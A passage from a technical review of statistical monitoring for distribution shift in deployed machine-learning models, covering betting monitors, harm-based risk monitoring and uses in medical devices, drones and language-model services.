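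For gradual drift, the choice of reference set can matter even more. Pullu and colleagues describe a fixed reference set, taken from a period before any drift, and a moving one, made up of the inputs just before the current window. Suppose a sensor takes 100 readings a day and its mean rises by 0.01 standard deviations daily. A one-sided 5% test that compares each day with the day before raises an alarm on 5.8% of days, barely above the false alarm rate, however long the drift lasts. The same test against the first day's readings reaches 80% power after 35 days.

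A reference set that grows with the stream also absorbs shifts. Suppose 100 normal inputs come first, and every later input scores higher than all of them. The first shifted input gets a p-value of about 0.01 at most. But later ones are also ranked against earlier shifted inputs, so the average p-value rises to 0.25 for the 100th and 0.45 for the 900th, close to the 0.5 expected without a shift. Vovk and colleagues saw this in some of their experiments, where the wealth stopped growing as red wines became the "new normal". Kuang and Xia (2026) note in *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales* that the effect is strongest when the shift comes early.

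A fixed reference set prevents this, but it makes the bets unfair because the same sampling error affects every p-value. With 100 reference inputs, the p-values of normal inputs typically average about 0.47 or 0.53 instead of 0.5. A gambler who learned the direction of this error could reach a wealth of 20 after about 600 inputs, even with no shift.

Liu and colleagues borrow a remedy from earlier work and tax every bet by enough to cover the possible error. With 1,000 reference inputs and a 5% risk that they are unrepresentative, a shift has to move the average p-value more than 0.043 away from 0.5 before the gambler can profit.

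Kuang and Xia calculate the correct odds instead. With nine reference scores, a normal input has a 1 in 10 chance of ranking above them all. If it does, the reference scores are probably a little low, and the chance that the next input also ranks above them all rises to 2 in 11. Bets at these odds are fair without a tax. But the odds also adapt to shifted inputs, so after an immediate shift, the average gain per input halves once the stream is about as long as the reference set. Kuang and Xia prove that a fixed reference set limits the power of any monitor whose guarantee holds for every distribution *p*.

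A fixed reference set also goes out of date. If someone investigates a change and finds it harmless, the operator can replace the reference set with newer data. This is safer than updating it automatically, which would also incorporate harmful changes.

### Learning what to test

Most of these monitors use a score chosen in advance, so they detect only shifts that affect it. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor that revises its score as data arrive. It estimates when a change might have begun, trains a classifier to distinguish inputs after that point from earlier ones, and applies the classifier to the next input. The return on the monitor's bet is the classifier's output for that input minus its average output for a calibration set of normal inputs. A Shiryaev–Roberts total accumulates the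 results.

The gambler may not use the calibration set or past returns to choose the classifier, since either could reveal the sampling error in the calibration set. The guarantee on average run length becomes exact only as the calibration set grows. In simulations, 30 calibration inputs were enough to meet the target.

One version of the monitor trains its classifier on embeddings. Another uses the answers to yes-or-no questions that a language model proposes about the inputs, such as whether a review mentions a restaurant's atmosphere. An ensemble averages the two. The fixed monitors used for comparison were conformal test martingales with scores such as an input's distance from the center of the normal data.

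| Data | Change | Shortest delays |
|---|---|---|
| Restaurant reviews | Mentions of ambiance rise from 52% to 88% | Language-model questions, then ensemble |
| Bird photographs | Yellow bills rise from 17% to 64%, or white crowns from 30% to 95% | Ensemble, then language-model questions |
| Edits to clinical notes | The vendor updates an AI scribe | Ensemble and embeddings |

Zhou and colleagues compared the monitors' delays at the same target average run length. On the reviews, the language-model version was only slightly slower than a monitor that knew the true direction of the shift. A fixed monitor given a written description of the shift was slow, which suggests that even an operator who foresees a change may struggle to turn that knowledge into a good score. With yellow bills, though, a fixed monitor of this kind was among the fastest after the top two.

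The clinical data came from rheumatologists at the University of California, San Francisco, who use an AI scribe to draft notes on patient visits. Each input was a clinician's edits to one draft. The vendor updated the scribe's model in February 2026, and all the adaptive monitors detected the change substantially faster than the fixed ones. The language model's questions also helped explain the change. For example, the share of notes from which clinicians removed redundant or unnecessary sections fell from 86% to 54%.

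This test covered one known update in one department. Zhou and colleagues built each test stream by drawing at random from 300 notes written before the update and 190 written after it, and the change came only 25 notes after betting began. The results therefore don't show how the monitors would perform after months of normal use. The researchers checked false alarms on unshifted reviews and photographs, but not on unshifted clinical notes. They also didn't run the language-model version on unshifted streams. They infer that it controls false alarms because it shares a procedure with the other versions.

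Many of the rheumatologists reported that the update had improved the notes, which were better structured and had less unnecessary information. The shift that the monitors had correctly detected was an improvement.

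## Does an alarm mean that the model is failing?

A shift can be harmless, like the update to the AI scribe. Whether the model makes more mistakes afterwards depends on where *p* and *q* differ and on how well the model does there. Likewise, a model can classify an individual outlier correctly and a normal input wrongly.

### Harmless and harmful shifts

To define harm, the operator chooses a loss and a tolerance. The loss is a number from 0 to 1 that measures how bad a prediction is, and the model's risk is its average loss. If the loss is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one, the risk is the error rate. A shift is harmful if it raises the risk by more than the tolerance.

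Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, use simulated data in which the inputs of two classes form two round clouds. In one example, the centers are four standard deviations apart, and the share of class 1 falls from 70% to 30%. About a dozen inputs are enough to detect such a large shift, but the error rate of the best rule for the old data rises only from 2.1% to 3.0%. In another example, the centers are two standard deviations apart, and class 1 starts at 25%. The error rate of the best rule for the old data rises from 12.7% to 26.0% if the share of class 1 grows to 75%, but drops to 8.7% if the share falls to 10%.

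Whether a shift is harmful depends on the choice of loss as well as on the shift itself. The clinic's model misses 10% of diseased scans and wrongly flags 5% of healthy ones. When the disease rate doubles from 10% to 20%, the model's error rate rises from 5.5% to 6.0%, which is harmless if the tolerance is one percentage point. But the number of missed patients per 1,000 scans doubles from 10 to 20, so an operator who counts only missed patients could reasonably call the same shift harmful.

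Real data contain harmless shifts too, such as the slanted sixes in MNIST and the rotated objects in COIL-100. A model can also start making more errors when its inputs have not shifted. Suppose a new guideline lowers the threshold for treatment, so that 10% of the clinic's scans, all of which the model correctly passed as healthy before, now count as diseased. The error rate rises from 5.5% to 15.5%, but neither a batch test nor a per-input detector can detect the change, because the scans, the detector's scores and the model's outputs have the same distributions as before.

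### Monitors that stop wrong predictions

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that researchers should judge a monitor of single inputs by the wrong predictions it stops. They define the scope of a model *f* as the set of inputs that it classifies correctly:

*D*_f = {*x* : *f*(*x*) = Ω(*x*)},

where Ω(*x*) is the correct answer. The ideal monitor rejects every input outside this set and accepts every input inside it. Unlike the reference distribution, the scope changes whenever the operator retrains the model.

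By this standard, even a perfect OOD detector makes mistakes. It rejects unfamiliar inputs that the model would have classified correctly, which makes the system less available, and accepts familiar inputs that the model gets wrong, which makes the system less safe. To measure this problem, Guérin and colleagues simulated a perfect detector by using the known origin of each image. They paired each of three collections of normal images with nine sets of outliers: three with new classes, three with changes such as blur or brightness, and three with adversarial changes. They used two networks for each pair, for a total of 54 scenarios.

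In the 18 scenarios with new classes, the perfect detector typically missed more than 7% of the network's errors, and the errors it missed were all on normal images. In the scenarios with altered images, it missed a larger share and also rejected many images that the network had classified correctly.

These figures depend on how common outliers are, and they would be much worse in most deployments. Suppose a model misclassifies 5% of normal images, and 10 of the 10,000 images it receives belong to unknown classes. The model makes about 500 errors on the normal images and 10 on the unknown classes. A perfect OOD detector would prevent only those 10, about 2% of all the errors.

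Guérin and colleagues also compared six real monitors, which ranked differently on recognizing outliers than on catching errors. One monitor, Outside-the-Box, caught the largest share of errors but did not stand out at recognizing outliers. It accepts an input if the network's features fall inside boxes around the features of the training data. When the researchers left misclassified training images out of the boxes, the share of errors it caught rose from 75% to 77%, and its precision stayed at 68%.

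A score's weakness at detecting outliers can be useful for preventing errors. Softmax scores tend to do poorly at separating ambiguous normal photographs from outliers, and critics of OOD detection count this against them. But a monitor meant to stop errors may do well to flag an ambiguous photograph, because the model is more likely to be wrong about it.

There are still good reasons to flag unfamiliar inputs. If an image belongs to none of the model's classes, as when a chest model receives an X-ray of a hand, every answer the model can give is wrong. In the scenarios with new classes, every flag from the perfect detector therefore stopped an error. The model may well be right about other unfamiliar inputs, but the operator's test results provide little evidence that it is. Where mistakes would have serious consequences, that lack of evidence can justify a human check. Guérin and colleagues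 recommend including outliers in the tests of error monitors, so that a monitor gets credit for rejecting an outlier only if the model was wrong about it.

They also consider a less ambiguous definition, under which a batch of images is "out-of-distribution" if the model's accuracy on it falls below a chosen limit. But this definition can't be applied to individual images.

### Detectron: a batch test that involves the model

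*A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan, 2022) presents Detectron, a batch test that looks for harmful covariate shift without labels. A covariate shift changes the distribution of inputs but not the relation between inputs and correct labels. Detectron checks whether the training data determine how to classify the new inputs. If they do, any classifier that fits the training data well has to agree with the deployed model on the batch. If they don't, it should be possible to train classifiers that are just as good on the training data but give different answers on the batch, which means that the deployed model's answers there are partly arbitrary.

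The procedure has four steps:

1. Train a new classifier of the same type as the deployed model on the original labeled data, with a small reward for each batch input on which it disagrees with the deployed model. For a batch of *m* inputs, the reward is 1/(*m* + 1), so disagreement on the entire batch is worth less than one correct answer on the training data.
2. Set aside the inputs on which the new classifier disagrees, and train another classifier to disagree on the rest. Continue until there are five classifiers or no inputs are left.
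3. Compute the disagreement rate, which is the share of the batch on which at least one new classifier disagrees with the deployed model.
4. Repeat the first three steps on 100 samples of unseen reference inputs, each as large as the batch. Raise an alarm if the batch's disagreement rate is higher than 95% of the reference rates.

The last step is necessary because flexible classifiers can also learn to disagree on normal inputs. With enough training, they disagree on nearly everything in both sets, and the difference between the sets disappears. A second version of the test averages the classifiers' probabilities for each input and measures how evenly the averaged probabilities are spread over the classes. It then uses a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to compare the results for the batch with those for the reference inputs.

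Ginsberg and colleagues tested very small batches from three sources: CIFAR-10.1, a later set of photographs resembling CIFAR-10; Camelyon17, tissue slides from several hospitals; and heart-disease records from several hospitals. The table shows how often the second version of Detectron raised an alarm at a 5% false alarm rate, alongside the best result from any other method at each batch size.

| New data | Method | 10 inputs | 20 inputs | 50 inputs |
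|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | Detectron | 35% | 56% | 92% |
| | Best other method | 33% | 52% | 74% |
| Camelyon17 | Detectron | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| | Best other method | 42% | 62% | 89% |
| Heart disease | Detectron | 45% | 88% | 100% |
| | Best other method | 15% | 51% | 98% |

The gain over other tests is impressive on the medical data, but the guarantee concerns shift, not harm. The 5% limit applies when *p* = *q*. The paper's theorem considers a classifier that agrees with the deployed model on the training data, and compares its disagreement on *n* unseen batch inputs with its disagreement on *n* unseen reference inputs. If nothing has shifted, either set is equally likely to show more disagreement, and the two sometimes tie. The probability of more disagreement on the batch is therefore at most

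½ (1 − C(2*n*, *n*)/4ⁿ),

where C(2*n*, *n*) is the number of ways to choose *n* items from 2*n*. For *n* = 10, this is 41%. A higher probability proves that the distributions differ, but not that the model is less accurate. The practical test also departs from the theorem, because it measures disagreement on the same inputs that it used for training. Splitting a batch of ten would leave too little data for either purpose.

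All three shifts in the experiments clearly lowered the models' performance, so the results don't show how often Detectron would raise an alarm over a harmless shift. Detectron can also miss a harmful shift if the deployed model is very simple, because all models of its type that fit the training data may make the same predictions, even where those predictions are wrong.

*On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (2025) proposes a replacement for the loss function that rewards disagreement. The two losses are equivalent for two classes, so the choice between them matters only when there are more. The paper compares them on heart-disease records with five levels of severity.

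*Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025), which Krishnan co-wrote, addresses harmless shifts directly. It describes a monitor called D3M, which learns a range of plausible final layers for the network during the original training and doesn't train new classifiers for each batch. D3M draws random versions of the predictions from this range, records the highest rate of disagreement with the deployed model, and compares it with the rates for reference samples. It doesn't need the training data after deployment, which is useful when those data are patient records.

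One test of D3M used a model trained on hospital records from before 2018 to predict whether a patient would die within 14 days. The model's performance hardly changed over later half-year periods, and D3M raised fewer alarms than the other methods. Another test used a model trained on adults aged 18 to 52 and added older patients to the new data. Performance clearly fell, and all the methods detected the shift.

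D3M was less dependable with few inputs. On batches of 20 heart-disease records, its detection rate averaged 25%, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points between runs. The comparison with Detectron may also make D3M look better than it is. Nguyen and colleagues give 10% as the false alarm rate for these experiments, but their figures for the other methods are identical to those Ginsberg and colleagues reported at a 5% rate.

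### What unlabeled data cannot show

D3M comes with a proof that it detects harmful shifts and raises no alarm over harmless ones, but the proof needs assumptions about the shift and the correct labels. Any method needs such assumptions to guarantee this. Suppose a shifted batch arrives without labels. The model's predictions on it could all be correct or all be wrong, and the inputs, scores and predictions would be the same in both cases. A monitor that uses nothing else must therefore raise an alarm with the same probability in both. If it raises an alarm over the harmless shift at most 5% of the time, it also detects the harmful shift at most 5% of the time, however large the batch is.

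For the same reason, no calculation on unlabeled inputs alone can put a useful upper limit on the model's error. Assuming that the relation between inputs and labels has stayed the same helps only where the reference set contains inputs similar to the new ones. Disagreement among classifiers shows only that the model could be wrong about the new inputs, and the model can still be wrong when the classifiers agree.

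An operator can check whether the model is failing by labeling a modest number of inputs. If 59 randomly chosen predictions from a large batch contain no errors, the operator can be 95% confident that the error rate on that batch is below 5%, because a model with a higher error rate would pass this check less than 5% of the time (0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 4.8%). One sensible use of an input alarm is therefore to decide when to pay for labels.

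### Monitoring the risk itself

When labels arrive regularly, the operator can test for harm directly. Podkopaev and Ramdas replace the null hypothesis *p* = *q* with one about the risk. Let *R*₀ be the model's risk on the reference distribution, *R*ₜ its average risk over the first *t* deployment inputs, and ε the tolerance. The null hypothesis is

H₀: *R*ₜ ≤ *R*₀ + ε for every *t*.

A shift that leaves the risk within the tolerance satisfies this hypothesis, however different the inputs look. Neither risk is known exactly, so the monitor computes an upper limit *U*₀ for the old risk from labeled reference data and a lower limit *L*ₜ for the new risk from the labels received so far. It raises an alarm when

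*L*ₜ > *U*₀ + ε.

If the null hypothesis is true and both limits are correct, then *L*ₜ ≤ *R*ₜ ≤ *R*₀ + ε ≤ *U*₀ + ε, so a false alarm can occur only if at least one limit is wrong. The operator might allow each limit a 2.5% chance of error, which keeps the probability of *ever* raising a false alarm at or below 5%. Like the betting monitors described earlier, the lower limit holds at all times simultaneously, so the operator can check it after every label. The guarantee still holds if labels come late or the distribution keeps drifting.

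In the simulation where the model starts with an error rate of 12.7%, Podkopaev and Ramdas used 1,000 labeled reference inputs, which put *U*₀ about 2.5 points above the old risk. With a tolerance of 5 points, *L*ₜ has to pass about 20.2% to raise an alarm. A new error rate of 19% is harmful by the operator's definition, since it exceeds the old rate by more than 5 points, but the monitor will probably never raise an alarm for it, even after a million labels. To narrow the gap between *U*₀ and the old risk, the operator needs more labeled reference data.

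They also tested the monitor on altered images. With digits from MNIST and a tolerance of 10%, clean images caused no alarms. Moving the digits within the frame was the only alteration that was consistently harmful, although it looks the least harmful to a person. For CIFAR-10, they monitored a system that returns a list of possible labels, and counted an error when the list omitted the correct one. They added fog at three levels, and only the densest fog was consistently harmful at a tolerance of 5%. A good test for shift would have raised alarms over the lighter fog too, given enough images.

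Small increases in risk take longest to detect. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) reports that the expected delay of a related monitor is longer when average loss rises less.

An average over the whole deployment is also slow to reflect a late failure. If the error rate jumps by 20 points after 1,000 normal inputs, the average takes another 333 inputs to rise by 5 points, even if every error is known. The operator can restart the average from time to time, but must then account for the added chances of a false alarm.

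The labeled inputs also have to be representative. If only patients whose scans the model flags have further tests, the clinic can count false positives but not missed cases of disease.

### A few labels and many predictions

Labels are often too expensive to collect for every input. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, combine a few true labels with many guesses from another model, such as a larger network or a language model. The null hypothesis and the alarm rule stay the same, but the estimate of the risk becomes

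(average loss on unlabeled inputs, judged by the guesses) + (average of true loss minus guessed loss on labeled inputs).

For example, suppose the guesses imply an error rate of 20% on the unlabeled inputs. On the labeled inputs, the guesses imply 18%, but the true rate is 14%. The guesses overstate the error there by 4 points, so the estimate for the unlabeled inputs is 20% − 4% = 16%.

The correction removes the bias on average, however bad the guesses are, so the false alarm guarantee holds without assumptions about the model that makes them. Good guesses make the estimate more precise, which leads to earlier alarms. The monitor also multiplies the guessed losses by a weight that it learns from earlier data, so that poor guesses have less influence.

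In the experiments, one labeled and 15 unlabeled inputs arrived at each step. The researchers allowed a total false alarm probability of 25%, which is high for a monitor that might take a model out of service. In the first task, they gradually added noise to CIFAR-10 images, and the true risk passed the limit at step 600. The new monitor raised an alarm around step 760, and a monitor that used only the labels did so around step 800. A monitor without labels raised no alarm.

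In the second task, a language model answered exam-style questions, which became harder after step 200. The average risk passed the limit at step 280. The alarms came around step 500 with the guesses and around step 530 without them. A stronger model made better guesses and led to an earlier alarm, at step 450 on average with GPT-4.1 compared with step 509 with Qwen2.5-VL-3B.

The guesses shortened the delay after the limit was passed, by 20% in the first task and 12% in the second. That is useful, but most of the evidence still came from the labels. Zhang and colleagues point out that monitors without labels rely on hard-to-check assumptions about how well the deployed model's confidence matches its accuracy.

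### Data fault or population change?

A correct alarm shows that the inputs have changed but not why, and the cause affects how much harm the change does. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, give the example of a music service that predicts which subscribers will leave. Recorded listening falls sharply. People may be listening less, in which case more of them will leave. Or a failed join between two database tables may have replaced many listening counts with zero, and the subscribers are as loyal as before. The recorded inputs can look the same in both cases, but the remedies differ and the model's accuracy can too.

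Existing ways to estimate performance without current labels usually assume one of these causes. Importance weighting assumes that the population has changed, and gives more weight to old, labeled subscribers who resemble the current ones. Optimal transport assumes that only the recorded values have changed, so it matches current subscribers with old ones and borrows their labels. Leest and colleagues tested how far each method's estimate was from the model's true F1 score, a measure between 0 and 1 that combines the share of flagged subscribers who really leave with the share of leavers whom the model flags:

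| What changed | Error if performance is assumed unchanged | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subscribers listen less | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| A join fails | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method works well when its assumption is true. When it is false, the estimate is worse than assuming that nothing has happened.

Their own method uses records from the data pipeline, such as whether each join succeeded and how old each listening count is. It introduces the same faults into old, labeled data, reweights those data to match the current population on the fields that the faults didn't affect, and then measures the model's performance. In tests on the subscriber data with missing values, its average error in the F1 score was 0.068, compared with 0.099 for importance weighting and 0.112 for assuming no change. For a model of loan defaults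 with missing values, however, assuming no change gave a slightly smaller error.

The method can also estimate how a repair would affect the predictions, by removing one fault at a time from the altered data. In a simulated 12-week deployment with five faults, the join failed for many subscribers in week 6, but fixing it would hardly have improved the predictions. A change in how the system recorded payment types mattered more. In week 12, replacing outdated listening counts with fresh ones would have lowered the F1 score.

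All this assumes that current subscribers still behave like those in the reference data. In week 8, the share of subscribers who left almost doubled from the week before, and the model's performance fell sharply. The decline would have happened even without the simulated faults, and Leest and colleagues could not establish its cause. Their estimate missed the decline, and the labels that revealed it took 37 days to arrive.

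## What goes wrong in safety monitoring when one replaces the other?

Operators without up-to-date labels rely on input monitors to decide whether to trust a prediction, recalibrate a model or keep a system running. They can make the wrong decision when they use evidence about a whole population to judge a single input, or vice versa.

Four mistakes of this kind are easy to make. The statistics explain how each would happen, and experiments have demonstrated some of the underlying weaknesses. But the warnings from tool makers and researchers describe possible failures, not ones observed in real deployments.

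### A quiet dashboard as clearance for each input

Suppose a drift dashboard shows no shift, so the operator lets every prediction from that day through unchecked. Someone could then act on the prediction for an individual outlier. With 10,000 inputs in the batch and as many in the reference set, a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test would usually miss even a hundred outliers.

One of the batch tests in DataEval shows how far a large batch can dilute a few outliers. It uses an autoencoder's reconstruction error, which is high when the network rebuilds an input badly, and computes

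*z* = (average error in the batch − average error in the reference set) / (σ / √*n*),

where σ is the standard deviation of the reference errors and *n* is the batch size or 75, whichever is smaller. The developers capped *n* because the test would otherwise raise alarms over trivial differences in large batches. At the 5% level, the average error has to rise by 1.645/√75, or 0.19 standard deviations. Ten outliers among 10,000 inputs would need errors about 190 standard deviations above normal to raise the average that much. A per-input detector that used the same errors could flag each of them at a small fraction of that distance.

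The cap is sensible in a test for broad changes, but it becomes dangerous if someone takes a pass to mean that every input is acceptable. DataEval's warning about anomalies in passing batches doesn't include an example of an operator being misled.

### A steady flag rate as proof of a stable population

A clinic's detector flags 5% of scans every month, so the staff conclude that the patients haven't changed. They see no reason to recalibrate the model or reconsider what its results mean.

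In the earlier example, the share of diseased patients doubled from 10% to 20% while the flag rate stayed at 5%. The model misses 10% of diseased scans and wrongly flags 5% of healthy ones. Before the change, a patient whose scan the model passed as healthy had a 1.2% chance of being diseased:

0.1 × 10% / (0.1 × 10% + 0.9 × 95%) ≈ 1.2%.

After the change, the chance is 2.6%. A doctor who sends patients home after a negative result would take more than twice the previous risk, and the detector would give no warning.

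A flag rate can also stay the same because two changes cancel out. The rate may hardly change if a hospital retires an old scanner whose images often trigger flags and, at the same time, starts seeing more patients with metal implants, whose images also trigger flags.

Some monitoring routines keep the share of inputs flagged steady by design. The example code in DataEval's *Out of distribution data* sets the threshold at the 95th percentile of the reference scores. If someone refits the detector to the latest data every month, the detector will flag about 5% of similar inputs, whatever those data contain.

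This mistake is an inference from the arithmetic, not a result of the medical-imaging drift studies.

### A benchmark AUROC as evidence about gradual drift

An operator may choose the monitor with the highest AUROC on a public benchmark. That score measures how well the monitor distinguishes individual out-of-distribution inputs from normal ones, but not how likely it is to detect a population that changes a little every day, or how quickly it would do so.

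In the earlier example of gradual drift, a sensor's average reading rises by 0.01 standard deviations a day, so after 30 days it has moved by 0.3. For bell curves of equal width, a shift of δ standard deviations gives an AUROC of Φ(δ/√2), so the AUROC for telling a new reading from an old one is

Φ(0.3/√2) ≈ 58%.

A batch test would detect the shift with 80% power from 69 readings, if the operator knew the old distribution, even though an AUROC of 58% on the same readings would look close to useless on a leaderboard. Another monitor might have an AUROC of 99% on images of unfamiliar objects but use a score that the drift doesn't affect. An operator who chose by AUROC would buy the second monitor and miss the drift.

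Experiments support part of this argument. In tests by Dadalto and colleagues, the detector GradNorm could recognize photographs of new classes but not cartoons and paintings, which shows that success on one kind of shift may not carry over to another. The shift in these tests was abrupt, so only the calculation supports the claim about gradual drift.

A better test would replay the operator's own past data with a slow change added. The monitor would run at its intended false alarm rate and update its reference set on its usual schedule, because adding drifted data to the reference set can hide the drift. The operator would then compare the delays before an alarm.

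### Blocking inputs after a batch alarm

After an alarm, an operator may want to remove whatever caused it. Suppose 200 of the clinic's 1,000 new scans show disease, up from the usual 100 per 1,000. A classifier trained to tell new scans from old ones ranks the diseased scans as most likely to be new. The clinic blocks the top 100 and lets the model process the rest.

All the blocked scans come from sick patients, but the ranking can't identify the 100 extra ones. Of the 900 remaining scans, 100 (11%) show disease. That is so close to the old rate of 10% that a new batch test would probably pass. The dashboard would then make it look as if blocking had solved the problem, even though half the sick patients had lost access to the model.

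DataEval includes a per-input detector that could encourage this response. The detector first splits the reference set at random and trains classifiers to distinguish the halves. The halves differ only by chance, so the classifiers' scores show how much variation comes from noise. The detector sets a threshold two standard deviations above the average of those scores. It then trains classifiers to distinguish reference inputs from new ones, and flags the new inputs whose scores exceed the threshold.

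With equal numbers of old and new scans, an ideal classifier would give each diseased scan a score of ⅔, compared with an average of about ½ in the noise run. If the noise had a standard deviation below 0.08, the detector would flag every diseased scan as out-of-distribution, even though scans like them make up a tenth of the reference set. This failure is also inferred. The detector could work well on inputs unlike anything in the reference set, such as a new type of object.

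### Medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has asked for evidence on how to monitor AI-enabled devices after their release. In the FDA's *Request For Public Comment* (2025), the agency lists changes that can affect a device's performance and asks manufacturers, hospitals and others how they detect and respond to them. The document is for discussion only and is neither draft nor final guidance, so it imposes no duty to use any particular method. But the changes it lists call for different ones:

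- To detect a change in patient demographics, a hospital needs a batch test, preferably on recorded attributes such as age and sex as well as on the images.
- A change in data inputs could call for either method. A new scanner alters every image slightly, which suits a batch test, while a corrupted file or an X-ray of the wrong body part needs a per-input detector.
- A new clinical guideline can change the correct answer without changing any scan. Only new labels can reveal that.
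- To detect changes in how doctors use the device, the hospital has to record what they do with its results. A batch test could then compare, for example, how often they overrule it from month to month.

The FDA groups changes in patient demographics and data inputs under the label "data drift (or concept drift, or model drift)", and names clinical guidelines and user behavior as additional factors. A manufacturer that relied on a single drift test on the inputs would miss some of these changes.

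The agency also names bias as a possible result of drift, and checking for bias can take a lot of data. Suppose a hospital wants to be 95% confident that its model misses fewer than 5% of the diseased patients in one group. Even if the model makes no mistakes, the hospital needs 59 confirmed cases from that group. If the group makes up 1% of patients and 10% of its members are diseased, finding those cases will take about 59,000 scans, or about eight years at 20 scans a day. Hospitals would have to pool their results or deliberately collect cases from the group.

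According to the FDA, many devices are evaluated mainly on past data or static benchmarks, which are not designed to predict behavior in changing conditions. The FDA also asks what should trigger a more intensive evaluation and how organizations define a decline in performance. A batch alarm is a reasonable trigger because it gives organizations a reason to collect labels, but they need the labels themselves to define a decline in performance.

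The FDA plans to finalize its guidance on managing AI-enabled devices over their whole life. In *AI as health care*, the law firm Hogan Lovells interprets that guidance to mean that developers are expected to set up post-release performance monitoring that can identify drift.

The FDA already has final guidance for retraining. The nonbinding guidance, dated August 2025, covers what a Predetermined Change Control Plan for an AI-enabled device should contain. A manufacturer can submit such a plan to describe changes to a device before making them. The Congressional Research Service explains in *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* that a change to an approved device then needs no supplementary application, as long as the change is consistent with the plan and the device remains safe and effective. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) advises companies to link each foreseeable update to rules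 for data, testing and monitoring, and then to carry out the update exactly as planned.

A poor choice of monitor could therefore become part of the plan. If only a rise in individual flags triggers retraining, a change in the patient mix may never lead to an update. The manufacturer may keep retraining over harmless shifts if every batch alarm is a trigger. The plan could instead call for labeling data after a batch alarm and using the labels to decide whether to retrain. After retraining, the operator also has to recompute the calibration scores of any detector that uses the model's features, because those features will have changed.

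### Drones and other vehicles

An aircraft can't wait for a batch to fill before it reacts to what its camera sees. Torens, Jünger and colleagues tested monitors for this setting in *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components* (2025). In their scenario, an air taxi approaches a landing site, and a neural network checks the camera images for people on the ground. If the network finds anyone, the aircraft must abort the landing.

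The researchers used a drone at a German airfield, with puppets in place of people. They defined an operational design domain, the set of conditions in which the network is meant to work, partly from the training data and partly from engineering judgment:

| | Aircraft may operate at | Network is designed for |
|---|---|---|
| Height | 0–100 m | 20–50 m |
| Speed | 0–15 m/s | 0–10 m/s |
| Camera angle | −45° to +45° | −10° to +10° |

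The limits matter because people cover fewer pixels in images taken from higher up, and high speeds can blur the image. The monitor also measures each image's brightness, color saturation, complexity and number of edges, and compares them with fixed limits and with their distributions in the training images. Torens and colleagues conclude that the flight tests indicate a benefit for performance and safety. The tests were at one airfield in good weather, so they are weak evidence about other places and conditions.

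A batch test would be too slow for this decision. At 30 images per second, the sensor test that needed 69 independent readings would take 2.3 seconds. In that time, a drone flying at 10 meters per second would cover 23 meters, and a car at 100 kilometers per hour would cover 64 meters. The real delay would be longer, because successive images are so similar that 69 of them contain far less information than 69 independent readings.

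The aircraft's response to a flag matters as much as the speed of the check. Torens and colleagues build on ASTM F3269, a standard practice for aviation in which a safety monitor switches control to a simpler recovery function when the outputs of a complex function cross a preset limit. They extend this arrangement to the neural network's inputs.

A one-minute approach contains 1,800 images, so a detector with an ordinary false alarm rate of 1% would raise 18 false flags on average. If every flag aborted the landing, the aircraft would be unusable. To keep false aborts below 1% of landings by dividing that 1% among the images, the operator would need at least 179,999 independent normal images for calibration, and images from the same flight wouldn't count as independent.

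Treating each landing as one unit needs far less data. The operator records the highest score from each of 99 normal landings and aborts a new landing as soon as any image scores higher than all of them. If the landings are exchangeable, the probability of a false abort is at most 1% per landing, averaged over the possible sets of 99 normal landings. For any particular set, the true rate could easily be two or three times that average.

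A batch test is more useful for decisions about a fleet. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) suggests that regulators ask applicants how they will detect and manage data drift, declining performance and unexpected behavior after deployment. EASA doesn't specify a test or say when drift should ground aircraft. A test that compares one summary from each landing across the fleet could detect a shift after about 70 landings, which a large operator might complete in a day. The result would come too late for those landings but early enough to restrict or stop the next ones.

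The agency's definition of an operational design domain, which Torens and colleagues quote, covers both the range of each condition and its distribution. A per-input check can enforce the range, but only a batch test can check the distribution. Suppose the aircraft takes the decisive image of the landing site once per landing, and the training images were taken at heights spread evenly between 20 and 50 meters. If the aircraft always takes that image between 45 and 50 meters on a new route, every image is within the range, but people always appear near the smallest size in the training images. Under the training distribution, the probability of three such images in a row is only 1 in 216.

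The definition of "out of distribution" is less helpful. Torens and colleagues define it as data sampled from a different distribution than the training data, and add that data collected at a different time are likely to qualify. Taken literally, that could include every image from every later flight. Their monitor is narrower and more practical, flagging single images with unusual measurements.

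Retraining is a separate decision here too. EASA's March 2024 guidance covers only models that developers freeze at approval, so an operator following it can't respond to drift by letting the model keep learning in service. The guidance also describes the operational design domain as a framework for choosing training data and monitoring data in operation, so both should follow the same description of normal conditions.

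These rules are still developing. In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, in response to the EU's AI Act. In June 2026, it opened a ten-week consultation on a new version of the guidance that extends to more automated systems.

### Language-model services

A developer of a language-model service can screen each message with a misuse classifier and also analyze usage in aggregate. The classifier helps the service decide, before it answers, whether to refuse a request. Aggregate analysis helps with slower decisions, such as whether to investigate a pattern, change a policy or add a safeguard.

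Suppose messages on a sensitive subject normally make up 1,000 of every million, and one day the number is 1,200. If the messages are independent, the standard deviation is about 32, so the rise is more than six standard deviations and a batch test would detect it. The cause might be misuse, a news story or a school assignment. If the developer responded by blocking the subject, at least 1,000 of the 1,200 blocked messages, or 83%, would be the usual traffic.

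The messages may not be independent either. One customer's automated program could send all 200 extra messages, so the developer should also count the accounts and the people or organizations behind the change.

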